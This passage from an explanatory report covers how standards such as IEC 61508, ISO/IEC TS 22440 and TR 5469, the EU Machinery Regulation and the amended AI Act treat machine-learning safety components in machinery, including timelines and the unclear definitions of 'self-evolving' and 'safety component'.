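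Voting on the final text of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026. IEC's public summary of that text includes a clarification about AI and software technology classes but gives no details about the three classes, so the draft's rules may have changed. According to the summary, requirements on AI, human factors and security are limited to the hazard and risk analysis and to references to outside guidance. The new edition therefore probably won't contain a full method for learned components.

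The edition was still unpublished in mid-November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists early 2027 as the expected date. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is also unfinished. ISO/IEC registered its first part, on requirements, in May 2024. According to ISO/IEC's schedule, the comment period for the third part, which will contain examples, closed on 11 April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues still listed the specification as a committee draft in October 2026.

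Its scope is close to that of the technical report, but BSI's description also includes AI that helps verify safety functions, such as a tool that writes tests. If the third edition is published first and keeps the rule for class II, developers will have to combine it with requirements that are not yet final.

### What force these documents have

ISO and IEC documents are not laws. The foreword to IEC's 2025 draft of Part 4 describes all IEC publications as recommendations for international use. They differ in what they ask of a company that chooses to follow them:

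| Document | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Information and guidance, with no requirements | ISO/IEC TR 5469 |
| Technical specification | Can contain requirements, usually for a subject that is not ready for a full standard | ISO/IEC TS 22440, in preparation |
| International standard | Requirements for anyone who claims to comply | IEC 61508 |

A contract or law can make any of these documents binding by referring to it. Ladkin notes that courts take both requirements and guidance from the IEC as evidence of what the profession regards as good practice. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements, but a manufacturer who ignored it might still have to explain that choice after an accident.

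If the European Commission lists a standard as harmonised with an EU law, authorities presume that a product which complies with the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer may still choose another way to meet them. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) points out that IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive. Machine makers have instead relied on ISO 13849 and IEC 62061.

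Standards can restrict a technology without being laws. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that strict standards and regulations currently limit railway companies to using AI for functions that are not safety-critical. They find that existing laws and standards together do not give clear guidance on what safety-critical AI would have to achieve.

### Self-evolving safety components in the Machinery Regulation

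The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026), a guide for importers, stresses that there is no transition period.

The regulation's list of products that need the strictest assessment includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It also includes machines with built-in systems of this kind that perform safety functions. Manufacturers cannot declare on their own that these products comply, even if they have followed harmonised standards. They must involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products.

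The driverless transport vehicle whose speed control keeps learning in service clearly belongs to this category. The new regulation provides a procedure for assessing the vehicle, but not the proven method that Mattiuzzo and colleagues found missing under the old directive.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is less clear whether the term covers a network whose weights no longer change after training. The term suggests learning in service, but one could argue that the network's behaviour evolved during training. The narrower meaning seems more natural, but it would let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment for a forklift truck's pedestrian detector if its weights were fixed, even though it would raise most of the same problems as a detector that keeps learning.

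Until the new regulation has harmonised standards, manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to also consider the current state of science and technology, to reduce the risk of liability. This makes documents such as ISO/IEC TR 5469 more important in practice than their formal status suggests.

### Safety components in the AI Act

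The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats certain AI systems as high-risk, including safety components of products that require outside assessment under the product laws it lists. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other duties, manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep records and arrange for human oversight.

European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed both the dates and the treatment of machinery. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July 2026 as the day it took effect. The main dates are now:

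| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone AI systems, such as those used in recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI safety components in products |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation |

The two AI Act dates follow the political agreement of May 2026, as summarised in AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*.

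The AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These will still cover only AI systems that count as high-risk under the AI Act, so whether they apply can also depend on what "self-evolving" means. If the forklift's detector does not need an outside assessment, the new requirements may not apply to it. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own harmonised standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

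In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticise this arrangement. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake does not engage. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They object that workers must wait until August 2028 for specific protection, and that standards cannot create rights that are missing from the law.

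The Machinery Regulation will apply for more than 18 months before the AI requirements for machinery have to be in place. Moving machinery out of the AI Act did not by itself cause this delay, because the act's own duties for safety components now start on the same day those requirements are due. The greater uncertainty is over the requirements themselves, which still have to be written and which either the European Parliament or the Council can block.

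European Union legislators also wanted a narrower definition of "safety component". According to the introduction to the 2026 regulation, an AI system performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for purposes such as assisting users, improving performance or automating work do not qualify.

An engineering analysis can classify a component differently from the AI Act. The provider of the driverless transport vehicle could describe its learned speed control as performance optimisation, even though people's safety depends on it. Assessors working to IEC 61508 would treat the speed control as part of the safety function, however the provider describes it. The AI Act's original definition also included components whose failure would endanger people, so the legal classification depends largely on how authorities apply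 that idea under the amended text.
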